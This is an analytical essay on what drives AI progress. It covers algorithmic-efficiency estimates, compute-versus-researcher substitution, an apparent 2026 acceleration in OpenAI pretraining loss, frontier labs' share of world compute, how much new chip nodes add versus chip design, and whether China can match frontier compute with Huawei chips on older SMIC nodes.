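Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. In Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted dozens of statistical models to published results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

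This figure allows a rough split between compute and algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and better algorithms make each unit 2.8 times as effective, effective compute grows about 13 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal multiplications as equal steps, more compute supplies 59% of that growth and better algorithms 41%. Across the confidence interval for the halving time, compute's share ranges from 47% to 72%. On this evidence, compute has contributed more than algorithms, but probably not by much.

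*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress with two similar ones, Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and a separate estimate of about 3 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes gains from RL and other training after pretraining. It also measures progress in models that are catching up, which can learn from a stronger model's answers, while a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

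Most of these estimates treat algorithms and compute as independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The Epoch AI study implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Based on the literature, they attributed less than another tenfold gain to innovations they had not tested. That left a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

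Gundlach and colleagues then trained two designs at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which most language models used until about 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute rose, so its advantage grew with scale. By extrapolating to large training runs, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes that much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from larger training runs.

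In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho accepts their main point, with some reservations. But how much it changes current estimates is open to dispute. The transformer dates from 2017, and most of the other innovations tested gave about the same gain at every size, so the result applies more to the 2010s than to the years since. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that labs probably measure progress from one model to the next, every few months, and that compute grows too little in between to distort the measurement much.

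Davidson uses invented numbers to show how measured algorithmic progress can include an effect of scale. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3 times. If the lab instead ran the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 algorithms might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The difference of 0.8 comes from the larger scale, so a lab with no new chips would not have gained it.

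*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, also suggests that progress is slower at small scale. Patel and Han trained models on every combination of the public model recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, well below the usual estimate of about 3 a year. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of what a frontier model takes.

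Patel and Han think the 3.7 figure understates how much model design matters, because much design research makes large training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable and memory and bandwidth run out, and new designs remove these obstacles. Such designs save little compute in small models and don't help a lab that lacks the chips to train larger ones.

### Whether research can replace chips

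A lab with few chips could still look for better algorithms by hiring more researchers or running AI systems that do research. Whether that works depends on how far research labour can substitute for the compute that experiments use. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using estimates of staff numbers, pay, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period, and the labs' response gives an estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution from the previous section.

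Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, which measures how easily labs can substitute between compute and researchers, depends on what counts as research compute. If it is the number of operations, σ is about 2.6, and labs can easily replace one input with the other. But labs may need to test ideas near the size of the models they are going to train, so Whitfill and Wu also divided each lab's compute by the size of a frontier training run, which gives the number of frontier-scale experiments the lab could run. By that measure, σ is about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extra researchers without extra compute add almost nothing.

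The two results differ because frontier training runs grew. Labs bought far more compute as it became cheaper, which looks like substitution, but each frontier run also used more of it, so the number of large experiments per researcher changed much less. The data are too limited to show which measure is right. Four labs over eleven years give at most 44 observations, and all the labs faced similar prices, so the estimate depends mostly on changes over time. During those years, the labs were also learning that larger training runs produced better models, which would have led them to buy more compute even if prices had not fallen.

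Gundlach and colleagues' results support the pessimistic measure for innovations like the transformer, whose full value appears only at scale. The data improvements in Patel and Han's experiment support the optimistic one. Researchers can test a new text collection by training small models on it, and Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers could do the same. But they also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for a lot of mediocre text. The reply to the objection that algorithms could replace chips is partly right, because a lab can find some improvements with little compute but needs nearly as much compute to find others as it needs for the model it hopes to improve.

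### The faster fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

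Steady growth in compute cannot produce that acceleration, because a scaling law predicts that loss would fall more slowly over time. Kaplan's 2020 exponent implies that lowering a loss of 0.8 by 0.156 in a year would take about 75 times more effective compute, while the earlier rate, from a loss of 0.9, would take only about 1.6 times more. Both figures are approximate because OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Kaplan's exponent comes from web text. Chip supply grew by far less than 75 times in a year, so most of the acceleration must have another cause.

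One possible explanation for the jump is that AI systems are speeding up research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute in a few months. The size of the jump is consistent with this. At 13 times a year, two years of missed growth in effective compute comes to about 160 times, more than enough to explain nine months at the new rate. The explanation also fits Mowshowitz's (2026) observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5.

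Some of the change could also be measurement error. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI had little test data. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons between earlier and later models. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

The long flat stretch may matter more for the compute premise than the recent fall. OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and 2025 with almost no improvement in pretraining, so most of the gains must have come from RL, reasoning and other work after pretraining. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in open-weight models, which anyone can download. At a constant pretraining loss, their score on an index of many benchmarks rose 52%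 as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. RL and reasoning also take compute, so a good part of progress came from using compute differently, which a count of pretraining operations misses.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* This supports the idea that more compute contributes to AI progress, but the company did not separate the two causes, so it is not clear how much of the improvement came from compute alone.

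### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Even if AI progress depends mostly on compute, it need not depend on this year's chip output, because a lab can get more compute from chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, which Epoch AI calculated from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power the company disclosed. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The AI labs at Google and Meta had perhaps half of their parent companies' chips, since the rest served cloud customers and ran systems such as advertising and recommendations. The five labs together probably had less than half of the world total, though Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

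OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock of compute, so its share of that stock rose. A lab can raise its share quickly by renting existing chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's stock grows for only a few years. Epoch AI supposes that the two companies together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5 times a year, in line with recent sales, their share doubles in a year and a half, and they would need every AI chip in the world in about three and a half years, in the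 first half of 2029. Other users will not give up all their chips, so the real limit would come sooner.

After that, frontier labs could grow only as fast as the world's compute. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. It expects progress to continue even with constant spending, because the industry would still add chips for years and the chips would still improve. If a lab's compute grew 2.5 times a year instead of 4, and algorithms improved at their usual rate, its effective compute would grow about 7 times a year instead of 11. That is about a fifth slower on a logarithmic scale, and the slowdown would be larger if algorithmic progress also slowed because labs could run fewer experiments.

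## What smaller transistors add to AI chip performance

Better chips have added about as much compute to the largest AI supercomputers as larger numbers of chips have. How far AI progress depends on leading-edge manufacturing depends on how much of that improvement in chips comes from smaller transistors and how much from chip design.

### What a new node gives

Besides fitting more transistors on a die, a new node cuts the energy each one uses to switch. Designers can keep that energy saving or run the chip faster at the old power. TSMC told investors in July 2026 that A14, due in volume in 2028, will be 10 to 15% faster than 2 nm at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, with a density gain of close to 20%. The previous step was about as large. LaPedus (2025) reports in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* that, according to a TSMC vice president, 2 nm is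 15% faster than 3 nm or uses 30% less power, and is more than 15% denser.

If a designer moves an accelerator to A14 and keeps its die area and power the same, the die holds 20% more transistors, so each can use only 83% of its former power. Running a transistor at its old speed takes 70 to 75% of its former power, and the remainder allows perhaps 3 to 7% more speed. With more transistors running slightly faster, the chip does about 24 to 28% more work. A designer who is short of power but has plenty of silicon gains more by keeping the old speed, which yields 33 to 43% more work per watt.

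*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits growth curves to the rated speeds of Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. For the best chip of each year, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 68.7% a year, and speed per watt grew 55.4% a year. The table compares nine years of that growth with three steps the size of A14, one every three years.

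| | One node step | Three node steps | Nvidia's best chips over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per chip (same area and power for the node steps) | 1.24 to 1.28× | 1.9 to 2.1× | 111× |
| Work per watt | 1.33 to 1.43× | 2.4 to 2.9× | 53× |

The per-chip comparison is a little unfair because the power use of Nvidia's best chips also rose from 171 W to 1,100 W over the whole period. The per-watt comparison avoids this problem. On a logarithmic scale, three node steps would account for 22 to 27% of the measured gain per watt.

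### Memory cells and cost

Much of an accelerator's die is SRAM, fast memory that keeps data close to the arithmetic circuits. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's main 3 nm process has a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the same size as its 5 nm cell, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). Logic circuits became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser in the same step, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. If SRAM fills half of a die and logic the other half, the whole die becomes only about 1.23 times denser.

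Reports conflict on whether 2 nm ended the stall in SRAM cell scaling. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave a cell size of 0.0175 square micrometres before TSMC presented its results. TSMC's later paper, which LaPedus describes, gives 0.021 again. Nobody disputes that 2 nm packs 38.1 megabits into a square millimetre, compared with 32 for the 5 nm generation, a figure Lammers gives in *Semiconductor Digest*. The 0.0175 figure is about what you would get by assuming that a smaller cell produced the whole gain in density. TSMC attributes the gain to the new transistors, which allow 512 cells on each shared wire instead of 256, so the array needs less supporting circuitry.

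Cost has followed a similar path. At 3 nm, TSMC had to print some layers in several EUV exposures, which raised manufacturing costs, as James explains in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. In a later version, it returned to single exposures for some layers and gave up some density. Patel and Ahmad (2022) wrote in SemiAnalysis that shrinking "finally costs more". But the wafer prices used in earlier sections, about $17,000 at 5 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm, imply that a logic transistor becomes about 26% cheaper and a memory cell 18% more expensive, so the average cost on the half-logic, half-memory die falls by 4%. These prices come from different years and methods, so the actual change could easily be a small increase.

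### Where past gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the sources of Nvidia's chip performance gains in several talks. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, with the H100, which can do 4,000 trillion, a thousandfold gain in about ten years. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the Blackwell B200, a 5,000-fold gain. "Process" is his word for the manufacturing node, and the shares in the last column are on a logarithmic scale.

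| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share, K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Second die | none | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | |

*Number formats* contribute the most. The K20X did its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers because Nvidia had built it for graphics and scientific computing. Neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers, and a multiplier's energy use rises with the square of the number of bits, just as long multiplication takes four times as much work with six-digit numbers as with three-digit ones.

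*Complex instructions* spread a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. Dally's figures, scaled to an old 45 nm process, put the energy of fetching and decoding one instruction and its data at 30 picojoules. A single multiply-and-add, which counts as two operations, takes only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy in the old design was overhead. Nvidia's matrix instruction does 128 operations for 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 of overhead. Energy per operation therefore falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to Dally's 12.5.

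*Sparsity* means skipping multiplications by zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip half the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Developers have to prune and retrain a model to use this, and many of them never get the doubled speed.

Dally explained how he arrived at the process figure in a June 2026 lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The node names, 28 nm and 4 nm, imply a sevenfold gain, but he measured a threefold gain in performance per watt. He added that the spacing of the metal wires had also shrunk by slightly less than a factor of three. Davies and Sankaralingam, cited in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), separately reached a similar estimate. They found that going from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up transformer models by at most 2.9 times, whereas a doubling in each of three generations would have given eight times.

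Epoch AI's hardware data list several speeds for the same chip. The node can't explain differences between these speeds, so they can be used to check the other factors. The H100 does 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits. Its tensor cores, the circuits that execute matrix instructions, do 490 trillion in a slightly shortened 32-bit format, a gain of 7.3 times from specialised circuits. Shorter formats raise this to 990 trillion at 16 bits and about 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, and sparsity doubles it again. Together, these gains account for the 59-fold gap that Epoch AI reports between the H100's 8-bit and 32-bit speeds. Its average for all chips is about 13, so Nvidia's best chips have gained more from design than most accelerators.

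Dally's totals are less reliable than his ratios. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that growth estimates like his compare 32-bit operations with 8-bit or 4-bit ones, which do less work, and so get a growth rate nearly double their own. Their 16-bit trend implies a gain of about 190-fold in ten years. A 2.5-fold gain from better manufacturing processes would then be about 17% of the total, compared with 13% in Dally's first breakdown.

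Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives an upper limit on the node's share, because new formats and tensor cores don't affect it. Its speed rose 16- to 20-fold between the K20X and Blackwell. Dally's slides give an overall efficiency gain of 1,250 times, a quarter of the overall speed gain, so the chip's power must have risen about fourfold. Ordinary arithmetic therefore improved four- or fivefold per watt, partly through better design, so the node's share of the efficiency gain is probably between 15 and 23%.

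Nvidia designs chips and outsources their manufacturing, so Dally has some reason to credit the designers. His performance-per-watt measure includes the energy savings from newer nodes but not the extra transistors, which designers needed to build thousands of multipliers into each die. The gains from design and manufacturing also multiply, so a small share on a logarithmic scale can still be large in practice. Without the threefold gain from better manufacturing processes, a B200 would do a third of the work for the same electricity.

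### From Blackwell to Rubin

Nvidia's latest generation change, from Blackwell to Rubin, is a convenient test of what smaller transistors add, because several other usual sources of improvement stayed fixed. Blackwell uses a 5 nm-family process that Nvidia calls 4NP, and Rubin uses TSMC's N3P, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Both have two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and both do their fastest arithmetic in Nvidia's 4-bit format. The figures below come from Nvidia, except for Rubin's memory speed, which is the reduced final figure.

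| | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations per second | 80 trillion | 130 trillion | 1.6 |
| 4-bit operations per second, training | 10 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion | 3.5 |
| 4-bit operations per second, inference peak | 10 quadrillion | 50 quadrillion | 5.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4 |

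Transistor count and ordinary arithmetic throughput both rose by a factor of 1.6, so 1.6 is a reasonable estimate of the node's contribution. That equals the full logic density gain from 5 nm to 3 nm, which is more than a die with a lot of SRAM should get. Slightly larger dies, or silicon outside the two compute dies, may account for part of the increase.

Training speed rose 3.5-fold. According to NVIDIA, each Rubin tensor core does twice as much work per clock cycle because it takes in twice as much data along one side of the matrices it multiplies. The node's factor of 1.6 and the tensor cores' factor of 2 multiply to about 3.2, and a faster clock could explain the remaining 8%. On a logarithmic scale, the node contributed about 39% of the gain, the new tensor cores 55% and the remainder 6%. Number formats and the number of dies contributed nothing. The node's share is about three times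 as large as in Dally's long-run breakdown.

Rubin's peak of 50 quadrillion operations per second for inference depends on new circuits that compress data containing many zeros, so the speed varies with the model. When a model writes its answer one token at a time, it rereads its weights from memory for each token, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Here Rubin's gain is closer to the 2.4-fold increase in its memory bandwidth, which comes from HBM4 rather than 3 nm logic.

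The node's contribution looks smaller when power is included. Rack power works out to 2.6 to 3.2 kW per Rubin, compared with 1.1 kW for a B300 chip alone. The rack figure includes CPUs and switches, so the two aren't directly comparable, but Rubin clearly uses more. If it uses over 62% more power than Blackwell, it does less ordinary arithmetic per watt, and the improvement in training per watt comes entirely from the tensor cores.

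### Gains that can be made only once

Chip designers can switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers only once. If large design gains like this are nearly used up, breakdowns of past performance gains understate how much smaller transistors will matter in future.

Complex instructions are the best evidence for this objection. They have already brought a 12.5-fold gain, and Dally estimates that the remaining overhead in current chips is about 11%, so removing all of it would make them only about 12% more efficient. A second die doubles a chip's speed but also doubles the wafer area it uses, so it doesn't increase the total compute a fab can produce.

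There is more disagreement about number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues think further gains from shorter numbers are implausible. Nvidia's 4-bit format already needs about four and a half bits per number, because every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor. That scaling, together with a careful choice of range, makes four bits almost as good as six. Dally concedes that the easy steps are over, but he expects designers to go "quite a bit less than four bits" and sees room for several more doublings. He also says Nvidia gets less from each new manufacturing process and more from chip design. Rubin is some evidence for his view, since its tensor cores doubled their output without a shorter format.

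If Dally is wrong, new nodes would become the main source of better chips, and chips would improve slowly. A new node like A14 every three years would double performance per watt in about six or seven years, while Nvidia's best chips have doubled it in about 19 months. Most further growth in compute would then have to come from making and powering more chips.

### When electricity is the limit

An operator with a fixed supply of electricity cares more about energy per operation than about the speed of each chip. If moving to a newer manufacturing node cuts that energy by 25 to 30%, the operator can do at least a third more computation with the same electricity, provided it has enough chips.

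The saving may be smaller in practice, because arithmetic uses only part of a chip's energy. In a research accelerator that Dally described in 2023, arithmetic took 47% of the energy, and storing and moving data took the rest. Data takes more energy to read from farther away. By his figures, reading a 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from the far side of the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. If a new node cut the energy used for arithmetic by 30% and left the rest unchanged, the accelerator would use 14% less energy overall.

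Operators can also save energy without a new node. Chips do more work per watt when they run below full power, and Nvidia says its power-management software lets a data centre fit up to 40% more Rubin accelerators into the same electricity supply with little effect on performance. If that holds outside Nvidia's own tests, the gain is about as large as a node step provides, but the full gain requires 40% more accelerators and therefore 40% more wafers. A step like A14 could provide 33 to 43% more work from the same power with only 11 to 19% more silicon, because the denser node fits more transistors on each wafer.

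## Can older manufacturing nodes do the job

The node premise is that older nodes cannot supply frontier amounts of compute at a bearable cost. But a new node improves an accelerator less than good design does, so relying on older nodes might only make compute more expensive. The increase depends on what else the designer lacks. It would be mild for a company that lacked only newer transistors, but severe for China, which also lacks the best memory and chipmaking machines.

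### If every fab had stopped at 7 nm

If chipmaking had stopped at 7 nm while chip design, HBM and packaging advanced as they did, the resulting hardware could be compared with a gigawatt of Rubin, which has about 350,000 accelerators in 4,900 racks, requires 55,000 wafers at 3 nm and costs about $50 billion.

Rubin's 3 nm process fits about 224 million transistors on a square millimetre. The best 7 nm-class process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million, according to a September 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI. At that density, a die of the same size does about half the work, so the cluster needs twice as many dies. This slightly overstates the penalty, because SRAM has shrunk less than logic. 7 nm is two node steps behind 3 nm, and each step saves 25 to 30% of the power, so circuits at 7 nm use 1.8 to 2.0 times as much energy for the same work. The cluster would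 need about 2 GW if that applied to all of its power use, or about 1.4 GW if it applied only to arithmetic, which took 47% of the energy in Dally's research chip.

| For the same compute | Rubin at 3 nm | Same design at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Racks of 72 | 4,900 | 9,700 |
| Logic wafers | 55,000 | 110,000 |
| Cost of those wafers | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
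| Power | 1 GW | 1.4 to 2.0 GW |
| Total cost, if it rises with power | $50 billion | $70 to 100 billion |

Making the chips at 7 nm instead of 3 nm takes more wafers, but the total wafer cost hardly changes because each wafer costs about half as much. The extra cost comes from packages, racks, buildings and electricity.

The links between chips also become harder to build. Matching one Rubin rack takes 144 accelerators in two racks, and if each accelerator exchanges data equally with all the others, half of the traffic must cross between the racks. Nvidia's network between Blackwell racks gives each chip only a ninth of the bandwidth it has inside the rack. Rubin's racks use copper for their fast links, but a designer could extend such links between racks with optical fibre, as Huawei does. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384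 chips with 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip. At that rate, 700,000 accelerators would need 12.6 million modules.

A doubling of cost is large, but it equals roughly nine months of growth in sales of AI compute, which increase about 2.5-fold a year. The penalty would increase with each new node that a world frozen at 7 nm missed. By 2028, when TSMC plans volume production of A14, that world would be four nodes behind, and its chips would use three to four times as much energy for the same arithmetic.

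Dwarkesh put a similar idea to Patel in March 2026. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does 312 trillion operations a second and a Blackwell chip a little over 1,000 trillion, so three old chips might replace one new one. Patel thought companies might go back to 7 nm if compute became valuable enough, but he called the ratio misleading because large models run on many chips at once. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, ran its model on groups of 160 chips. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in a rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. Spreading a model over more chips therefore slows it down. In Patel's example, Blackwell delivers about 20 times as much output as the older Hopper chips when each user receives 100 tokens a second, although its rated speed is only two or three times higher.

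This example also counts against Patel's conclusion. He notes that Hopper and Blackwell are made on the same node, so smaller transistors cannot explain the twentyfold gap. Better links, packaging and memory can explain it, and a designer at 7 nm could copy some of those improvements. Patel accepts that larger packages would work at 7 nm, but says some of Rubin's features would not.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

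SMIC has no EUV machines and prints its chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure follows from

half the distance between lines = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35, so their lines can be no closer than about 72 nm. Standard EUV machines, at 13.5 nm and 0.33, could in theory reach 20 nm. The closest wires are about 40 nm apart in TSMC's 7 nm process and closer still at 5 nm, too fine for one DUV exposure.

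Fabs get around this limit with multipatterning, which makes the pattern for one layer in several steps. They can print every second line in one exposure and the rest in another. They can also print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each with a thin film and then remove the lines. Two strips of film remain for every original line, so the pattern is twice as fine, and repeating the process makes it four times as fine. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which made the A100, relied on multipatterning.

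Each round of patterning adds steps where a flaw can appear, and the rounds have to line up. Patel puts the tolerable error between layers at around 3 nm. More rounds also keep each machine busy for longer, so a fab finishes fewer wafers. Epoch AI expects SMIC to reach densities equivalent to 5 nm this way, but not to go beyond that before 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20% denser than its current one, N+3.

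Lower yield matters most for large dies. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. The simple yield formula, e^(−A×D), where A is die area and D is defect density, then implies that a smaller share of larger dies would work on the same process.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
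| 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| 800 mm² | 64 | 12% | 8 |

Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and relies much more on SMIC. In the example, the smaller die size more than doubles the working silicon on each wafer.

### What Huawei's newest chips deliver

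The Ascend 950 comes in two versions, which have the same logic dies and do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. The 950PR, in production since early 2026, has 128 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to the kind in phones than to HBM. Huawei intends this version for reading the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB per second and is suited to writing answers.

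Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 6.75 times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950. Transistor density explains little of this gap. The B300's two dies cover about twice the area of Huawei's and hold about 130 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with a nominal 113 million for SMIC's process. Area and density together account for a factor of about 2.3, leaving a factor of about 2.9 for circuit design, clock speed and power. Against Nvidia's Rubin, the gap is 17.5 times, and density contributes a factor of about 1.9. Older transistors also hurt Huawei in other ways, because low yields favour small dies and higher energy use limits clock speed, but a large part of the gap comes from design.

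Huawei's chip compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, which gives Nvidia 3.4 times as many operations per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A company that mainly runs models, and whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, might therefore lose much less by buying Huawei's chip than the rated speeds suggest.

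Huawei also hopes to raise density without smaller transistors. Its LogicFolding technique stacks one logic die on another, and Huawei reports that its first stacked phone chip has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. Stacking lowers yield because both dies have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process.

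### Joining many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, and every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the system provides about 290 H100-equivalents. A single Nvidia Blackwell rack provides about 180 H100-equivalents with 72 chips. A Rubin chip performs like almost nine H100s, so a 72-chip Rubin rack provides about 630 H100-equivalents, more than two CloudMatrix systems.

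The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s. At this size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. The chips sit in racks of 64, with 16 racks to a group and a further layer of switches connecting the eight groups, so data between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. Nvidia quotes the speed at which any chip in a rack can reach the others, whereas Huawei's figure of about 1 TB per second is only the speed at which a chip can send data into the network.

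Mixture-of-experts models, for example, suit this design. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. When such a model is spread over thousands of chips, each chip holds fewer experts and the messages between chips are tiny. Huawei has published too little about its network's speed between distant chips for outsiders to judge how well this works in general.

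Chips made on older nodes use much more electricity for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its database of data centres, lists 170 MW of electrical power for computing equipment equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of the rack space is empty, so the chips in operation may need closer to 1.6 kW. A Rubin system needs about 0.3 kW for the same rated compute, a fifth as much or less.

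The Ascend 950 does not help. The same entry lists a planned building with capacity for 100,000 of these chips and about 135 MW of power, or 1.35 kW per chip. Matching a gigawatt of Rubin would take about 6.1 million Ascend 950s and more than 8 GW of power. Making their dies would take roughly 245,000 SMIC wafers at the yields above, and their memory would total almost nine times Rubin's. This penalty is far larger than the twofold penalty in the frozen-node experiment.

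China can bear the electricity cost more easily than most countries. Patel said in a 2024 interview, *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, that China could add a gigawatt of supply for a data centre with little trouble. Producing 6 million accelerators would be harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million of all types in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese buyers want more than it can make.

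Huawei's plans may have improved since Epoch AI made its projections. Shilov gives a speed of 120 quintillion operations a second for a future Atlas system of 15,488 chips, or about 7.7 quadrillion per chip. If these are 4-bit operations, the next Ascend would be almost four times as fast as the 950 and about twice as fast as Epoch AI assumed for 2028.

### Horinger and China's share of compute

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and used that as a guide to the power of the computers inside. They identified which buildings were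 running from moving fans and a plume of vapour, and used sales estimates to infer which chips Huawei had available four months before each building opened.

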